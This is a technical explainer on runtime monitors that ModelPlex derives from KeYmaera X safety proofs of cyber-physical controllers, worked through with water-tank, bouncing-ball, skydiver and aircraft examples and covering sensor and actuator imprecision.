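# Runtime monitors derived from safety proofs of physical controllers, and what they can detect about an adversary

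## What a safety proof of a controller covers and assumes

Runtime monitors derived from safety proofs are small checks that run alongside a machine's control software and report when the machine stops behaving like the mathematical model in which engineers proved it safe. These machines, such as trains, drones, and cars that keep their distance from the car ahead, are cyber-physical systems, meaning that software controls a physical process. Testing can show only that a machine behaved well during the tests, whereas a proof can cover every behaviour of the model. The monitors are needed because the real machine may behave differently from the model.

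*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method of the same name that computes runtime monitors from a proved model, along with a proof that the monitors are correct. The method builds on differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for statements about software and motion together, and on KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports the use of KeYmaera X on ground robots that avoid obstacles, railway systems and ACAS X, the next-generation collision avoidance system for aircraft. The gap between model and machine is harder to monitor when an opponent wants the machine to fail, because some of the proof's assumptions are then about someone with a motive to break them.

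### A water tank as a hybrid program

A model in dL is a hybrid program, written in a small notation that combines discrete steps (a controller opens a valve) with continuous motion that follows differential equations (the water rises).

| Notation | Reading |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | set x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | set x to an arbitrary real number |
| `?Q` | test: go on if Q is true, otherwise discard this run |
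| `α; β` | run α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | nondeterministic choice: run α or run β |
| `{x' = e & Q}` | let x change at the rate e for any length of time, but only while Q (the domain) stays true |
| `α*` | loop: repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| `[α]P` | P is true after all runs of α |
| `⟨α⟩P` | P is true after some run of α |

Safety statements use the box, `[α]`. The diamond, `⟨α⟩`, matters for monitors, which check whether at least one run of the model could have produced the change the sensors recorded.

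Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a water tank. Let x be the water level, m the maximum level and f the net flow, positive when the tank fills. Their first controller opens or shuts each of two valves by a nondeterministic choice, `v := 1 ∪ v := 0`. They then replace the valves with their effect on the flow, `f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ 1)`. The assignment lets f take any value, and the test discards every run in which f is outside the range the pipes can carry, one litre per second in either direction.

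Leaving the flow open like this is deliberate. Platzer gives two reasons for nondeterminism in models. First, modellers know little about what other agents will do. For example, it is hard to say exactly when the car in front will brake. Second, even where modellers could describe their own controller exactly, they may prefer a looser description because it is easier to reason about.

Next comes the plant, the part of the model that describes physical motion. Here it is `{x' = f & x ≥ 0}`: the level changes at the rate f, and the domain x ≥ 0 rules out a negative amount of water. As it stands, though, the model lets the water run for an hour between two decisions of the controller. So Mitsch and Platzer add a clock t, reset it at each decision, and put t ≤ ε into the domain. The number ε is the control cycle, the longest time between two runs of the controller. Finally they tighten the test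 on the flow. One cycle of the finished model, α for short, then runs three parts in order:

1. The controller picks a flow and the test checks it: `f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)`.
2. The clock goes back to zero: `t := 0`.
3. Clock and water run together, within the domain: `{t' = 1, x' = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}`.

The whole model is the loop α*, which repeats this cycle any number of times.

The bound (m − x)/ε is the flow that would fill the remaining space in exactly one cycle. For example, if m = 1 litre and a cycle lasts ε = 2 seconds, then at a level of 0.5 litres the controller may let in at most 0.25 litres per second. If it lets in that much for the whole cycle, the level ends at exactly 1 litre.

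The final test no longer includes the upper limit of one litre per second. With an empty tank and a cycle of half a second, the model permits an inflow of two litres per second, which the pipe cannot deliver. This does not compromise safety. A real tank fits the model if it reaches *at most* the states that the model can reach, so a model that allows more than the tank can do still covers it. A controller that uses only half the permitted inflow also fits, as does one that runs more often than every ε seconds, but one that runs less often does not.

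### The theorem and its invariant

Safety theorems of this kind have the form A → [α*]S, which means that if the initial condition A is true, the safety condition S is true after every run of the loop α*. For the tank, A is 0 ≤ x ≤ m and ε > 0, and S is 0 ≤ x ≤ m. If the tank's level starts within these bounds, it stays within them, however many cycles pass and whichever permitted flow the controller picks in each.

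No proof can go through the cycles one by one, since their number has no limit. The way around this is an invariant, a formula J that meets three conditions:

- A → J: it is true at the start.
- J → [α]J: if it is true before a cycle, it is true after all runs of that cycle.
- J → S: wherever it is true, the safety condition is true as well.

For the tank, J can be 0 ≤ x ≤ m. The middle condition takes a line of arithmetic. After a time t the level is x + f·t. If f is zero or negative, the level has not risen and stays at or below m. If f is positive, then f ≤ (m − x)/ε and t ≤ ε give x + f·t ≤ x + (m − x) = m. The lower bound needs no argument about the controller, because the modeller wrote the domain x ≥ 0 into the physics. This assumption is harmless for a tank, where water cannot go below empty, but similar assumptions are worth checking in models where the domain is less obviously true.

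The tank is unusually simple in that its invariant is the safety condition itself. Take instead a car that drives towards a wall and must not hit it. "The car is in front of the wall" is a fine safety condition and a useless invariant, since a car one metre from the wall at motorway speed satisfies it and is about to stop doing so. With braking deceleration b and speed v, the car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the invariant has to require at least that much room. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that makes 40 metres. (A controller that only acts once per cycle needs somewhat more before it may accelerate, for the same reason that ε appears in the tank's control rule.)

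### What the proof rests on

Some missing assumptions become apparent during the proof. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball dropped from height H, with the claim that it always stays between the ground and H. As first stated, the formula is false because it allows the ball to start with an upward throw, or gravity to be negative. The claim becomes provable once the initial condition includes v = 0 and g > 0 (Platzer also sets the damping to 1 to keep the formulas short). A theorem prover is very good at exposing such missing assumptions, because the proof cannot be completed until somebody writes them down.

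The proof does not establish that its stated conditions are true. In the tank example, they could be false in at least four places.

The first assumption is that the model of the physics is accurate. The equation x' = f neglects the influence of the water level on the flow, and any disturbance in the pipes. In a simulation with a two-second cycle and a maximum level of 1, Mitsch and Platzer let the real level follow x' = f + 1/20 for a while. Their tank had spare capacity, and a fail-safe action kept it from overflowing. If the same disturbance acts on the tank above, starting at level 0.5 with the permitted inflow of 0.25, the level reaches 1.1 after one cycle and the tank overflows, even though the controller followed its rule.

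The proof also assumes that the controller's cycle time never exceeds ε. The domain t ≤ ε excludes runs in which the controller is late, so the theorem does not apply when a processor stalls past that limit. The proof further assumes that the sensors and valves are exact. The control rule uses the true level x, with no separate variable for a measured level, and the actual flow always equals the value f that the controller sets.

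The last kind of assumption concerns other agents. The tank model assumes there are none, so nobody else adds water. Traffic models usually represent another agent's choices with an arbitrary assignment followed by a test, for example `a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)` for the acceleration of the car ahead. The proof then covers every driving style within those bounds, but none outside them. Mitsch and Platzer list unrealistically strong assumptions about other agents among the ordinary reasons why reality departs from a model, along with faults, uncertain sensor values and disturbed actuators. An assumption about an adversary, such as a maximum speed for a hostile drone, has the same logical form.

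The theorem is an implication about a hybrid program, and it stays true of that program even when one of these assumptions is false of the real machine. The overflow at 1.1 does not refute it, because the theorem never covered a tank with an extra twentieth of a litre per second. But the engineer can no longer use it to conclude that the machine is safe. Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" in this situation. The machine may well remain safe, but the theorem no longer proves it.

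Making the model more accurate fixes this to a degree, but a more detailed model is harder to prove anything about, and Mitsch and Platzer would rather have a result about a simple model than a failed attempt on a complicated one. Nobody can prove in advance that the real tank fits the model, since that would take an exact description of the tank. Whether a particular run fits the model can only be checked during operation.

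### Why the obvious runtime checks come too late

The safety condition 0 ≤ x ≤ m is easy to compute and the most obvious thing to check, but it is useless as a safeguard because the water has already spilled by the time the condition is false. Platzer's lecture slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, mark it "Too late to monitor" and consider which other parts of the theorem a monitor can usefully watch. The initial condition is easy to check if sensors can measure it, and the machine does not switch on if the check fails. A monitor can check each control decision and veto the bad ones. The physics has no source code to inspect, so a monitor has to observe the motion and compare it with the model.

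A monitor has to raise its alarm while the invariant J is still true. For most systems, J fails before the safety condition does, but an alarm raised when J fails is still too late. The car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared. If a sensor reading shows a gap of 39 metres, the invariant check raises its alarm well before the crash, but braking at that rate can no longer prevent it. The proof shows J → [α]J, so its guarantee covers only a system that is still inside J, and a verified emergency controller that takes over outside J has no such guarantee.

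Mitsch and Platzer add a second objection, which I find less obvious and more important for adversaries.

An invariant describes what stays true while the *model* runs. It does not show whether the real system follows the model. A tank at level 0.5 with a slow leak into it satisfies 0 ≤ x ≤ m for many cycles, although x' = f has been false since the leak began. Checking only the invariant during those cycles misses the evidence that the proof no longer applies.

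A useful check therefore has to look at steps as well as states. For example, it can test whether the latest change in level matches the flow and the time that passed, and whether the verified controller could have issued the next command. ModelPlex derives three monitors for such checks: one for the observed change, one for the command before it reaches the valves, and one for the margin the command leaves if the physics differs slightly from the model.

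### The Simplex architecture

When an alarm is raised, ModelPlex relies on a fallback, an idea it borrows from the older Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems while they run. Factories were keeping outdated software because a faulty update could stop production. Simplex let them run new software under supervision, with a trusted safety controller ready to take over. To demonstrate this, the team balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control code. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes the present-day form, which combines an unverified advanced controller that may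 contain neural networks, a simple verified baseline controller, and switching logic. The logic switches to the baseline whenever the machine is about to leave the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline can still keep it safe. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

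The fallback controller has its own model, which is subject to the same reservations. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the system's dynamics, so the original Simplex design may not work for the damaged machine. Maderbacher and colleagues make the more basic objection that many Simplex papers simply assume a verified baseline and correct switching logic, and that the guarantee is lost without the verification.

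### Kinds of evidence

Research on these monitors produces theorems, measurements, experiments, statistical estimates and case studies, which support different kinds of claims. A theorem covers every run of a model but does not by itself cover any physical machine. Measurements give a monitor's size and speed, or how far a machine departs from its model, for the recorded runs only. An experiment can show that a controller crashed less often with a monitor than without one under the conditions of the trial. Statistical estimates assign probabilities to things that no sensor reads directly, such as an opponent's intent, and their accuracy depends on how well past data match the present case. Case studies show that a method can handle one realistic design.

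Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studies the part of Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars, that steers the car along a planned path. The real control code was too complicated to prove things about, so Ishii replaced it with a looser model in which steering and acceleration are arbitrary within limits, and proved in KeYmaera X that the modelled car stays near its planned path and can reach its target. To check whether Autoware fits that model, Ishii recorded signals from the software running in two simulators and afterwards tested the recordings against the model's constraints. The simulated cars reached their targets to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. Those figures come from drives on one map of Shinjuku, in Tokyo, and could be worse on another road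 or with another vehicle without affecting the proof.

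## Theorems: turning a proof into a runtime check

In every control cycle, the tank's computer holds two states, one read in the previous cycle and one read now. Each state consists of the level x, the commanded flow f and the clock t. The tank complies with the model α* at that step if at least one run of the model starts in the previous state and ends in the current one. The model's transition relation is the set of all pairs of states that a run can connect in this way, so the tank complies if its pair belongs to that relation.

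A computer cannot use this definition directly because the set is infinite. ModelPlex replaces the definition first with a dL formula and then with ordinary arithmetic.

### Compliance as a formula

Write x, f and t for the previous readings and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the current ones. The compliance formula for the tank is

`⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`

The formula is true if some run of the model, started from the previous readings, ends with exactly the current ones. Mitsch and Platzer prove that it is true of a pair of states if and only if the pair lies in the transition relation, provided the two states agree on every variable the model never changes. A box in place of the diamond would require every run to end in the recorded state, which is impossible for a model with a free choice of flow.

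In principle this formula is already a perfect monitor, but to evaluate it the computer would have to search over any number of loop rounds, any real-valued flow and any duration before the next cycle starts. ModelPlex therefore does the search ahead of time, by attempting a proof that is bound to fail. KeYmaera X treats the compliance formula as a theorem and applies the rules of dL, which break the program down until only arithmetic is left. Any arithmetic that is always true drops out. The rest cannot be proved, because real tanks do not always comply, and it becomes the monitor. During operation the computer fills in the readings, and if the arithmetic comes out true, the proof is complete for that step. Platzer describes the result as a proof done mostly offline, in which a few measurements supply the parts that link it to reality.

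The arithmetic must imply the compliance formula, but the formula need not imply the arithmetic. The monitor therefore never passes a step that the model rules out, though it may raise an alarm over one that the model allows. A monitor that always raises an alarm is also correct in this sense, so a usable monitor must also stay close to the model. For the tank, only one step of the derivation departs from the model.

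### The water-tank monitor, step by step

The derivation starts from the compliance formula above. One round of α in that formula selects a flow, tests it, resets the clock, and then runs the plant within its domain.

1. Remove the loop. If one round of α can produce the recorded change, so can the loop, because a loop may run exactly once. The rule is ⟨α⟩P → ⟨α*⟩P, and it lets KeYmaera X replace the loop by its body.

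2. Take apart the controller. A sequence ⟨α; β⟩P becomes ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩P. An arbitrary assignment ⟨f := *⟩P becomes "there is an f such that P", and a test ⟨?Q⟩P becomes Q ∧ P. This leaves

   `∃f (−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ ⟨t := 0; plant⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺))`

3. Solve the differential equation. With the clock at zero and a constant flow f, the level after a time T is x + f·T. KeYmaera X first proves that this is a solution. Then it replaces the plant by the claim that there is a duration T after which the readings match, and that the domain was true at every moment s on the way:

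   `∃f (−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ ∃T ≥ 0 (∀ 0 ≤ s ≤ T (x + f·s ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε) ∧ x⁺ = x + f·T ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ T = t⁺))`

4. Fill in the unknowns. The formula claims that some flow f and some duration T exist, and its last two equations reveal which ones: f = f⁺ and T = t⁺. Substituting them removes both "there is" quantifiers.

5. Eliminate the remaining quantifier, "for every moment s". A level that changes at a constant rate is lowest at the start or at the end of the interval, so it is enough to test both ends. KeYmaera X gets this from quantifier elimination, a procedure that turns a formula of real arithmetic into an equivalent one without quantifiers.

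The result is the model monitor:

`−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε`

Only the first step makes the monitor stricter than the model, because every later step replaces a formula with an equivalent one. Suppose that m = 1 and ε = 2, and that the computer misses the reading between two cycles. The tank fills at 0.25 litres per second in the first cycle and 0.05 in the second, so its level rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and then to 1.0. The model can produce this change in level and flow in two rounds of its loop but not in one, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the tank followed the model. The stricter check means that the computer never has to consider more than the last two states.

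Mitsch and Platzer point out two mistakes that are easy to make when writing such a monitor by hand. One is to check t⁺ = 0 because the program contains `t := 0`. The clock keeps running after that assignment, so t can be as large as ε when the cycle ends. The other is to check the domain x ≥ 0 only at the end of the cycle, although it must also hold at the beginning.

Evaluating the finished formula takes time proportional to its length. Deciding whether such a formula is true for all numbers can take doubly exponential time, so ModelPlex does this part offline. Because computers round real numbers, Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic, which encloses each value between two floating-point numbers and accepts a comparison only if it holds for the whole interval. Rounding can then cause extra alarms but no false passes.

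### One cycle with numbers

Let the tank hold at most m = 1 litre, with ε = 2 seconds. The level is 0.4 litres and the controller commands an inflow of 0.25 litres per second. If everything follows the model, the sensor reads 0.9 litres after two seconds. If an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 litres per second also runs for the whole cycle, the sensor reads 1.0 litres.

| Condition | Reading 0.9 | Reading 1.0 |
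|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε | −1 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.3, true | −1 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.3, true |
| x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ | 0.9 = 0.9, true | 1.0 = 0.9, false |
| x ≥ 0 and x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0 | true | true |
| 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε | 2 ≤ 2, true | 2 ≤ 2, true |

At 1.0 the tank is full but has not overflowed. The safety condition and the invariant are both still true, so a check on either would not raise an alarm. The controller's rule would then allow a flow of zero for the next cycle, and with the extra inflow still running, the level would reach 1.1. The model monitor raises its alarm one cycle before the overflow.

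The alarm depends on the computer recording the commanded flow, f⁺ = 0.25. If f⁺ had come from a flow meter in the pipe, it would have been 0.3, the largest inflow the model permits. The monitor would then have passed the step, since 0.4 + 0.3·2 = 1.0. It detects the extra water only because it can compare the level with an independent record of what the controller ordered.

The monitor also can't detect what happens between two readings. If an unmodelled surge lifts the level to 1.05 after one second and an unmodelled drain lowers it to 0.9 by the next reading, the step passes even though the tank overflowed. A third weakness is that the model's equation for the level is exact, so a reading of 0.901 instead of 0.9 would violate it. Real sensors are never exact, so engineers have to build the expected error into the model before they derive the monitor.

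### Three monitors and their theorems

The model monitor checks the cycle that has just ended. ModelPlex derives two more monitors from the same compliance formula, and both check a command before it takes effect. In the table, "ctrl" and "plant" are the two parts of α, Q is the domain, and J is again the invariant. The equation x = x⁺ stands for one equation per variable that the program changes.

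| Monitor | When it runs | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | when new readings arrive, before the controller runs | ⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺), in practice ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺) |
| Controller monitor | after the controller has chosen, before the command reaches the actuators | ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ Q) |
| Prediction monitor | at the same point as the controller monitor | ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ Q ∧ [plant with deviation δ]J) |

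Theorem 1 of Mitsch and Platzer assumes that the safety theorem A → [α*]S has been proved, that the machine started in a state satisfying A, and that the variables the model never changes have kept their values. If every pair of consecutive states so far has passed the model monitor, then the current state satisfies the safety condition S. Each passed check shows that some run of the model connects one state to the next. Since α* allows any number of repetitions, these runs together form one run from the start to the present, and the safety theorem covers every such run. A corollary adds that the current state also satisfies the invariant J.

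This vouches for the readings up to now. It does not cover the next two seconds, in which a pipe may burst.

The controller monitor deals with the part of the future that the software decides. Its derivation has to get rid of the plant, because no water has moved yet when the monitor runs. For this Mitsch and Platzer use the fact that a differential equation in a hybrid program may run for any length of time, including zero. So if the domain Q is true, the equation can be skipped. For the tank, what remains is

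`−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ x ≥ 0`

Here t⁺ = 0 is correct because the clock has just reset. At a level of 0.4, this monitor allows a command of 0.25 and blocks one of 0.35 before any valve moves.

Theorem 2 requires a model of the form "controller, then plant" and a safety proof that uses the invariant J. J must be true in the current state, which a passed model monitor establishes. The control software must change only the variables that the modelled controller changes. If the command then passes, the verified controller could have made the same choice, J is still true, and the plant can continue from there. The software can be of any kind, since the theorem concerns only its output. If the plant behaved exactly as modelled, J would also be true at the start of the next cycle, because J → [α]J.

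Real plants are not perfect, and the prediction monitor allows for this by using a second, looser plant. In the tank's case, the exact equation x' = f gives way to f − δ ≤ x' ≤ f + δ, for at most ε seconds. The actual flow may fluctuate in any way between these limits. The monitor then tests whether J remains true in *every* state that this looser plant can reach. The level can rise to at most x + (f⁺ + δ)·ε, so the test on the flow tightens to

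`f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ`

With δ = 0.05 and a level of 0.4, the largest allowed inflow falls from 0.3 under the controller monitor to 0.25 under the prediction monitor, which is the command used in the worked example. A command of 0.28 satisfies the controller monitor, but the prediction monitor rejects it because it could raise the level to 1.06 in the worst case. The prediction monitor also rejects an inflow of 0.25 at a starting level of 0.5, the case that overflowed at 1.1 when the same extra water ran in.

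Theorem 3 adds the loosened plant to the premises of Theorem 2. If the command passes, J is true in every state that the loosened plant can reach within the cycle, including between readings. This guarantee applies to a real tank only if the tank never deviates from its equation by more than δ and the next check comes within ε seconds. If the extra inflow is 0.1 instead of 0.05, the prediction monitor still passes the command of 0.25, the level reaches 1.1, and the model monitor raises its alarm after the tank has overflowed.

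Mitsch and Platzer explain why a better monitor design would not remove the need for a bound on how fast the real system can change. Sensors deliver only samples, and without the bound, nothing follows from them about the states in between. They point to an earlier result that no procedure can approximate the reachable states from sampled points with a guaranteed error unless it has a bound on the derivatives. Without one, the monitors still detect deviations at the next sample and the fallback controller still responds, but its response is not guaranteed to be enough. The engineer has to supply the bound δ, and if the plant contains an opponent, choosing δ means assuming a limit on how sharply that opponent can manoeuvre.

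The theorems also determine the state in which the fallback controller takes over. Suppose the model monitor fails at a level of 1.0. If the previous command passed the prediction monitor and the deviation stayed within δ, then J is still true and the fallback controller starts inside the region its proof covers. It must also allow for the continuing inflow. At a level of 1.0, any outflow of at least 0.05 litres per second prevents overflow, and an outflow of one litre per second lowers the level quickly.

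The simulation with the extra twentieth of a litre per second also shows why one monitor is not enough. After four seconds, the controller monitor detected an unsafe command before it took effect. The fail-safe action drained the tank, and normal operation resumed. The unmodelled inflow began after twelve seconds, and the model monitor detected it at the next reading, two seconds later. Mitsch and Platzer point out that the controller monitor alone would have missed the inflow, since every command during it was within the rule. The model monitor alone would have detected the unsafe command one cycle late.

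### False assumptions that the readings do not reveal

A model can be wrong for a long time before any reading contradicts it. Platzer gives the monitors for the bouncing ball, whose model sets the damping coefficient c to 1, so that the ball leaves the ground as fast as it arrived. The main condition of its model monitor is

`2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²`

where x is the height, v the velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity. In effect, the equation requires the ball's energy to stay the same. Platzer notes that a real ball violates it, which exposes c = 1 as an unrealistic assumption.

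The monitor cannot detect the violation until the ball hits the ground. Suppose a real ball with c = 0.8 is dropped from 5 metres, and g is 10 metres per second squared. After 0.6 seconds it is at 3.2 metres and falling at 6 metres per second. Both sides of the equation are −36, so the check passes. The ball reaches the ground at 10 metres per second and leaves at 8. Now the left side is −64 and the right side is 36 − 64 = −28, so the monitor raises an alarm. Before the bounce, balls with c = 0.8 and c = 1 are observationally identical, meaning that they produce exactly the same measurements, so sampling more often during the fall would not reveal the false assumption.

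Quantities that the model leaves out are a bigger problem, because they appear in no monitor formula. Read strictly, Theorem 1 requires everything except x, f and t to stay constant, so it would not apply to the tank if the water's temperature changed. Mitsch and Platzer's Corollary 2 removes this restriction. It allows variables outside the monitored set to change arbitrarily, provided the set contains every variable that the model changes, that the safety statement depends on, or that appears in the monitor itself.

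The corollary makes the theorem usable outside a laboratory, but it also shows that the monitor's verdict does not depend on temperature. If warm water is softening a valve seal that will fail tomorrow, today's values of x, f and t contain no sign of it. The first sign will be a level that departs from the equation. Likewise, if a model of a hostile drone contains only its position and velocity, the monitor would give the same verdict whatever the drone's purpose or unused engine power.

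The maximum level m and the cycle time ε are constants in the tank's monitor. The model never changes them, so Theorem 1 assumes that they stay fixed. If somebody replaces the tank with a smaller one and leaves m = 1 in the software, the monitor will accept readings that should raise an alarm. Corollary 1 lets an engineer add checks such as m⁺ = m to the monitor, but these help only if something on the machine measures m.

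### Which models the method covers

By Theorem 4, monitor correctness is decidable, so an algorithm can always determine whether a candidate formula implies the specification of the model, controller or prediction monitor. By Theorem 5, synthesis is computable, so an algorithm can always produce a monitor from the model. Both theorems hold under conditions that remove every step where the prover would need outside insight.

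- Neither the controller nor the plant may contain loops of its own. The outer loop disappears in the first step of the derivation, but an inner loop would remain, and reasoning about it takes an invariant that somebody has to find.
- The differential equations must have solutions that real arithmetic can express, such as x + f·T. Otherwise the step that solves the equation is not available.
- For the prediction monitor, the deviation must be additive, with a bound δ that does not depend on the state. The disturbance itself may fluctuate within the bound, because for the states reached at the end only its average matters.
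- The candidate monitor, the invariant and the domain must be formulas of ordinary real arithmetic.

Mitsch and Platzer prove Theorem 5 twice. Their first proof lists all formulas and tests each one with the algorithm from Theorem 4. This would be hopeless in practice, and it might well stop at a formula that is never true. The second proof is useful because it shows that, under the theorem's conditions, some proof rule always applies while a program or quantifier remains, so the procedure cannot get stuck before it reaches plain arithmetic.

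The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Mitsch and Platzer obtained a controller monitor for a ground robot whose equations have no such solution, because deriving a controller monitor does not use the equations. In 2016, KeYmaera X derived controller monitors automatically but could not yet handle the differential inequalities in prediction monitors, although the theorems permit deriving those monitors too. The older prover, KeYmaera 3, needed manual help with the inequalities.

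The result also depends on the prover being correct. Platzer reports that the soundness-critical part of KeYmaera X has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. KeYmaera X relies on an external program, Mathematica or Z3, to decide questions of real arithmetic. Users either trust that program or, for problems of moderate size, have the prover check a certificate instead.

### Which assumptions a proof uses

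The derivation turns every restriction in the model into a condition of the monitor, including those the safety proof doesn't need, which cause unnecessary alarms. It would help to know which restrictions the proof needs, because only those affect the safety guarantee when they are false.

*A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer, 2023) extends the proof rules of dL to track this. Every elementary constraint and assignment in the model gets its own label before the proof starts, and the labels carry over as the prover splits the claim into smaller ones. At the end of each branch, each label gets a mark showing whether the programmer must leave the item as it is, may generalise it, or may remove it without breaking the proof. When branches are combined, each label keeps its strictest mark, so a constraint that only one branch needs has to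 stay.

The example is a skydiver whose closed parachute has no drag. One branch of the proof shows that the skydiver's downward acceleration never exceeds g. This branch only needs the drag coefficient to be nonnegative, so "the coefficient is zero" can be relaxed to "the coefficient is at least zero". Other branches need a stronger condition, and the final result keeps the original constraint that the coefficient is zero.

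Dotzel and colleagues prove that the calculus is sound, so the theorem stays true under any combination of the changes that the marks permit. They also prove that it is complete, so every true dL formula can be analyzed this way. The older alternative is mutation testing, which means changing the model and rerunning the proof. This takes a lot of computation because each attempt may require solving hard real-arithmetic problems.

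In each cycle, the skydiver may keep the parachute closed only above 100 metres, and only if another cycle of free fall will leave the speed below the value at which it would settle with the parachute open. The safety condition is a limit on the landing speed. The speed test alone guarantees this at any height, so the proof does not need the 100-metre test, which can be removed.

Dotzel and colleagues also list the speed test as removable, but this cannot be right, because without either test the skydiver in the model can fall all the way with the parachute closed. From 500 metres, with g = 10, the skydiver would hit the ground at about 100 metres per second, while the model allows landing limits as low as 6 if the open parachute settles at 5. This error does not refute the soundness theorem, which assumes that the rules that close a branch by arithmetic assign correct marks. Dotzel and colleagues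 leave the concrete procedure for assigning those marks to future implementations.

The water tank model also has a restriction that can be removed. Its safety proof uses the upper limit on the flow, the limit on the cycle time and the domain x ≥ 0, but not the lower limit −1 ≤ f. If the drain pipe can carry more than the modeller believed, and the controller drains 1.2 litres per second, the monitor derived above raises an alarm. If −1 ≤ f is removed from the model, the safety theorem still holds and the new monitor allows the command.

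## Theorems: checking with imperfect sensors and actuators

The tank's model monitor contains the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺, which readings from a real level sensor will almost never satisfy exactly. If an engineer loosened the equation by hand to accept any reading within, say, 0.05 litres of the prediction, the correctness theorems would no longer apply, because the loosened formula does not come from the proved model. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, instead put the imprecision into the hybrid program. The safety proof then has to cover the imprecision, and KeYmaera X derives a monitor with the right tolerance from the new model.

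### Actuators that miss their command

The wheels of a braking car may slip, so that the car slows down less than its controller ordered. To model this, the controller chooses a command u, the machine carries out some ũ within Δ of u, and the plant moves according to ũ for the rest of the cycle. No sensor reads ũ. The monitor therefore tests whether some permitted ũ accounts for everything that the sensors do read:

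`⟨α⟩ ∃ũ⁺ (x = x⁺ ∧ u = u⁺ ∧ ũ = ũ⁺)`

Theorem 3 of the 2018 paper states that if the invariant J is true before the cycle and this check passes, J is true afterwards. The theorem requires that ũ not appear in J and that the safety proof cover the model that includes the disturbance.

In the tank example, let m = 1, with a cycle of two seconds, a level of 0.4 and a commanded inflow of 0.25. If the valves are accurate to within 0.05 litres per second, the true inflow is between 0.20 and 0.30, and the monitor accepts any level from 0.8 to 1.0. It therefore accepts the unmodelled inflow of 0.05 that set off the exact monitor. This is safe because the controller's own rule now allows for the valve error in advance, using the tighter inflow limit that the prediction monitor imposed with δ = 0.05.

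### Some true value for the monitor, every true value for the controller

With an imperfect sensor, the hidden quantity is part of the state itself. Let y be the true value and ŷ the reading, which differs from y by at most Δ. Each cycle of the model now ends with a measurement, in which ŷ takes any value within Δ of y, and the controller decides from ŷ alone. (Safety proofs usually put the measurement at the start of the cycle. Mitsch and Platzer prove a lemma that carries the invariant over, so nobody has to redo the proof.)

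The monitor and the controller treat the unknown y in opposite ways:

- The monitor looks for *some* value within Δ of the old reading from which the model can produce the new reading.
- The controller has to be safe for *every* value within Δ of the reading. If J is true for all of them before a cycle, it must be true for all values within Δ of the next reading, whatever that reading turns out to be. Mitsch and Platzer name this property contraction safety.

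Theorem 4 combines them. If the check passes, the model has a run that ends with the new reading. By contraction safety, J is then true for all values within Δ of that reading. If the sensor stays within its tolerance, the real value is one of these, so J is true of the real machine.

Suppose the tank's sensor is accurate to within 0.05 litres and the controller ignores this. The sensor reads 0.9 while the true level is 0.95. The old rule permits an inflow of (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05, which raises the true level to 1.05 in two seconds. The next reading may be 1.0. The model predicts exactly this rise, from 0.9 to 1.0, for a tank whose true level started at 0.9, so the monitor passes a tank that has overflowed.

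A contraction-safe controller prevents this by keeping a margin of three tolerances. The true level may be 0.05 above the present reading, the next reading may be 0.05 above the true level at that time, and J must hold up to 0.05 above that reading. At a reading of 0.4, the largest permitted inflow falls from 0.3 to 0.225. The margin allows only for sensor error, so this controller is not enough by itself either. If someone pours water into the tank, the proof does not cover the result, and only the monitor can detect that the readings no longer fit the model.

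### Two aircraft

The main example in the 2018 paper is a collision-avoidance protocol for two aircraft at the same altitude. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship, the aircraft under control, also flies at constant speed and either goes straight or enters a circle. The safety condition is that the two are never at the same point.

The ownship may fly straight if M is greater than the sum of the two aircraft's speeds, where M is their relative speed multiplied by the distance by which they will miss each other if neither turns. If the sensor for the intruder's speed is uncertain, this condition must hold for every speed within Δ of the reading.

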